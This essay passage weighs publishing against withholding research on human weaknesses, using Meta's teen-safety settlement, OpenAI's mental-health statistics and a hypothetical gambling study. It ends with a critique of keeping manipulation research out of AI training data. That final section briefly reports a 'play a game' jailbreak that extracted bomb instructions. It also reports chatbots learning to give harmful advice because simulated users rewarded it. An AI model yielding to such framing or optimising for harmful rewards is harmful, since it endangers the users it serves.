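*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with the states less than ten days into a trial and admitted no wrongdoing. Companies settle for many reasons, so the payment doesn't prove the states' allegations. The verdicts and settlements also don't establish why Meta stopped Project Mercury. The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, relied on other internal documents and did not mention the project.

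Biedscheid found that Meta had failed to give people clear and accessible information about the risks, "hindering other stakeholders from understanding and performing their protective roles". Those stakeholders included parents and teachers. Meta had published regular reports, but an expert witness testified that the reports measured how well the company detected breaches of its own rules, not how often teenagers encountered the harm.

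The judge found that autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations encouraged compulsive use. But he declined to restrict them, partly because of free speech law and partly because he thought it would be unfair to ban one company from using them while its rivals kept using them. Instead, he ordered weekly notices to teenagers and a public education campaign about the risks.

This reverses the usual argument that a researcher should keep quiet if no repair is available. Biedscheid could not change the product, so he treated information as the remaining protection. His case was easier than the gambling team's, though, because every rival already uses endless scrolling and would learn nothing from a warning about it. Bookmakers would learn exactly what to write from a notice that contained the gambling wording.

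The lawsuits may also discourage other companies from running internal studies because, as the privacy group EPIC explains, the states relied heavily on studies that their lawyers had forced Meta to hand over. Biedscheid's order partly addresses this by requiring Meta to keep its data tools open to outside researchers. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers are qualified and which studies deserve access.

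### A company that published

OpenAI, by contrast, published estimates of how many people showed signs of mental distress when using its chatbot, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) puts the number of weekly users at the time at more than 800 million. The table applies OpenAI's percentages to that number. It also shows how often two versions of GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult test conversations.

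| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI wrote the definitions and the tests, and used software to mark the answers. Outside clinicians judged the improvement to be smaller, with the updated model giving between 39% and 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, an older model. Any two clinicians agreed about an answer only 71–77% of the time, so the result depends partly on whose judgement OpenAI used.

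Publishing the figures did not cause the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October, more than three weeks before the figures came out, and Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had previewed new safeguards in September. Outside pressure may have led to the update. Denver7 reports that outside experts had already called for improvements and that a family had sued over ChatGPT's role in a boy's death.

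The one lasting change OpenAI announced with the figures was to test future models before release for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, in addition to its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. Outsiders can also use the percentages to ask OpenAI about later figures, although it warned that these might not be comparable.

The risk of misuse was close to zero. A fraudster could not use the figures to identify users in distress or work out what to say to them. Knowing that 0.15% of users were emotionally attached to a chatbot, for example, would not help a fraudster find one. Meta could have published a similar summary of its research on teenagers without telling competitors how to keep teenagers on an app for longer.

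### When silence is the better choice

The argument for withholding a result is much stronger when the method is precise and cheap to use, the group at risk is small, and nobody knows of a fix. Suppose the gambling team studies people who have banned themselves from every licensed betting site, and finds a single sentence that brings one in ten of them back to betting. Licensed bookmakers aren't allowed to contact these people, so they have never tested messages on them. The likely misusers are unlicensed foreign sites that buy lists of email addresses and don't run careful trials.

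The early assumptions all now look sound. Anyone can copy the sentence, but few misusers have it, and the rest are unlikely to find it soon. If only one in ten misusers would otherwise learn the sentence, publishing it does less harm than withholding it only if the resulting repair prevents more than 90% of the harm. Phishing training prevented only about a tenth of clicks, and the regulator can't fine sites it is unable to locate.

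The group is also small enough that whoever runs the list of self-banned gamblers can write to each of them, whereas a newspaper article would mostly reach people who never gamble. The letter could warn them about messages that mention past wins, without repeating the sentence. Withholding the sentence would do little harm to research, because other researchers could still study why reminders of a win are tempting.

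Even then, the team should keep the sentence rather than delete it. A gambling helpline that had a copy could recognise it if callers began to receive it, and the team should then reconsider withholding it. Somebody outside the team should decide when the secrecy ends, since researchers who have moved on to other projects may never revisit the question.

Few real findings fit this description. Hackenburg and colleagues' most effective strategy was easy to use, but it worked on the general public and anyone might have thought of it. Kosinski and colleagues' predictions could expose small groups, but they required a large dataset. Researchers who believe they have an exception should be able to explain why misusers don't already know about it, because that is the assumption they are least able to check.

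### Costs of publishing that involve no misuse

Publication can hurt people even if no bookmaker reads the paper, for example by creating stigma. If newspapers report that a chatbot can spot a gambler who is about to relapse, an employer may become wary of anyone who mentions a past gambling problem. Some people will then stop mentioning it, even to those who could help. Researchers could check for this by asking helplines whether calls fall after the news comes out.

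How a weakness is described affects how much blame falls on the people who have it. Meta's presentation traced compulsive use to the teenage brain, which it called "about 80% mature". The same evidence supports saying that notifications bring teenagers back to the app more often, which directs attention to something Meta can change. The gambling team could likewise write that certain messages increase betting, rather than that former gamblers are easily led.

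Publication can also cause exaggerated fear, which is likely when the condition being measured is rare. OpenAI estimated that about 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. Among a million users, a detector that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would flag about 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The number of flags would be more than twice the true number of cases. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably and that its system produces some false alarms.

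Readers can also see how many people discuss a problem with a chatbot and wrongly conclude that the chatbot caused it. More than a million people a week may write to ChatGPT about suicide, but many would have had those thoughts without it. A frightened parent who takes the chatbot away might remove something harmful, or the only place where a child had mentioned the problem and received a helpline number.

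Fear may produce some of the distress that researchers then measure. If Stone is right about expectation effects, people who have read that Facebook makes them miserable will feel better when they stop using it partly because they expect to. The same publicity could make them feel worse while they keep using it. Alarming headlines would then make later studies harder to interpret. Meta has an obvious interest in this argument, but the problem affects any study whose participants know what the researchers are testing.

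General distrust, which Shevlane and Dafoe also warned about, is harder to measure. For example, a gambler who ignores every message about betting will also ignore those from a clinic. Useful warnings therefore need to be narrow. Biedscheid asked Meta for a "straightforward presentation of risks" and tools for dealing with them, and wrote that he did not mean the notices to frighten people. A research team could likewise state how many people a weakness affects, how uncertain that number is and what a reader can do.

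These harms are more often a reason to word results carefully than to withhold them. A rumour about a suppressed study can frighten people as much as the study would have, and they have no figures to check it against. The public learned about Project Mercury from the accusations of people suing Meta, which is a more alarming way to hear about research than most.

### Publishing the finding without the method

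A team can publish a finding and withhold the material behind it, as OpenAI did with its percentages. The gambling team could likewise report that a chatbot's wording brings ten more people in every hundred back to betting, without publishing the wording. Regulators would know the problem exists and roughly how large it is.

The drawback of withholding a method is that outsiders have to take the result on trust. Turner and colleagues discovered the distortion in the antidepressant literature only because they could compare the journals with the FDA's files. Without access to those files, 94% would have remained the best available figure for the share of trials with positive results. A team that withholds its method should therefore give the whole record to someone who can check it and has no stake in the answer. That person could publish a short statement about whether the result holds up.

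Publishing a finding without its method works badly when the finding reveals the method, as Fan and colleagues' ranking of explanations does. Even when it doesn't, the finding gives people who would misuse the method a reason to look for it, although they would still have to do the experiments. The gambling team's result is easier to publish this way, because people can know that an effective sentence exists without knowing what it is.

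### Confidential reports to regulators

A regulator can often do more with a private report than anyone else, but the antidepressant trials show that it can also hold the evidence for years without sharing it with the people who need it. Whoever sends a confidential report should agree with the regulator in advance on what it will do with the report, and by when.

The settlement between Meta and the states offers one model. It requires Meta to bring in an independent auditor with wide access to information, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. The auditor may take concerns directly to the states' attorneys general, who can go to court. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the office described it. Scientific American reports that the settlement will also set up a foundation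 to study teenagers' well-being online, so some of the research would no longer depend on Meta's willingness to do it.

Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request for a somewhat similar monitor because he thought the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure and what would count as passing. Instead, he wrote specific requirements into his order and told Meta to report its progress publicly twice a year. Both decisions suggest that a monitor needs a defined task and somebody to report to.

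For the gambling team, the agreement might give the regulator six months to find out whether bookmakers already use similar messages. The regulator would then have to publish what it found or explain to an outside panel why it needed more time. If it did neither, the team would publish the finding without the wording of the messages. The regulator would then face some of the pressure that disclosure deadlines put on software companies to release patches, and the dangerous wording would stay private.

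Small teams may find this hard to arrange, because a regulator has no duty to sign an agreement with a university. A team could still send the regulator the report and announce that it had done so. A newspaper or a legislator could then ask the regulator for a reply.

### Keeping human weaknesses out of training data

Another proposal would let people read research on human weaknesses while keeping it from AI models. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, the law professor Skladany calls for "datarails", a list of information that developers may not use to train a model. The list would cover research in neuroscience and behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make choices. The banned ideas would include loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and anchoring, the influence of the first number someone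 hears.

Skladany argues that companies can't foresee every trick that gets around a chatbot's safeguards. One hacker told ChatGPT that he wanted to "play a game" and got bomb-making instructions. A model can't repeat what it never learned, and removing a document before training is easier than policing every answer afterwards. Companies would have to record what they left out and let inspectors look at random samples of their data. Governments could also pay hackers to search finished models for forbidden knowledge.

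The gambling team could publish in full for clinicians, regulators and other scientists without making expert knowledge of relapse readily available to every chatbot user.

The plan's weakness is that models don't need textbooks to learn manipulation. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to give harmful advice because some simulated users rewarded it. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used a record of people's choices in simple games to learn how to steer them. Skladany accepts that a model might work out human weaknesses from the way people talk to one another, but thinks this is no excuse for doing nothing. This still leaves a large gap in the plan, because advertisements, novels and forum arguments are full of examples of manipulation.

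Skladany points to China's internet censorship as evidence that large-scale removal is possible. But a censor can search for the name of a square or the date of a protest. Everyday writing uses loss aversion without naming it, as in adverts that say an offer ends tonight, so a developer who removed the research papers would leave most examples of its use in place.

A user could also paste a banned paper into a prompt, or let a chatbot with internet access find it, so the ban would mainly stop a model from using the research unprompted. That could make accidental manipulation a little less likely, but it would delay a determined bookmaker by only a few minutes.

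Defenders would lose a good deal. A model trained without material on anchoring may be worse at warning shoppers about it, and a tool like DISARM has to name a tactic to explain it. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and some educational systems, kept separate from other AI. But someone with a gambling problem is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot for help than to log in to a specialised one.

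A much narrower version might work better. Developers could keep whole sciences in their training data and exclude only files that record which message was sent to which person and how much it influenced them. Such files are few, and the researchers who create them can label them. Hackenburg and colleagues built their predictor from this kind of data. The gambling team could label its own data and ask the large developers to respect the label, but a bookmaker who obtained the file could still train a small model on it.
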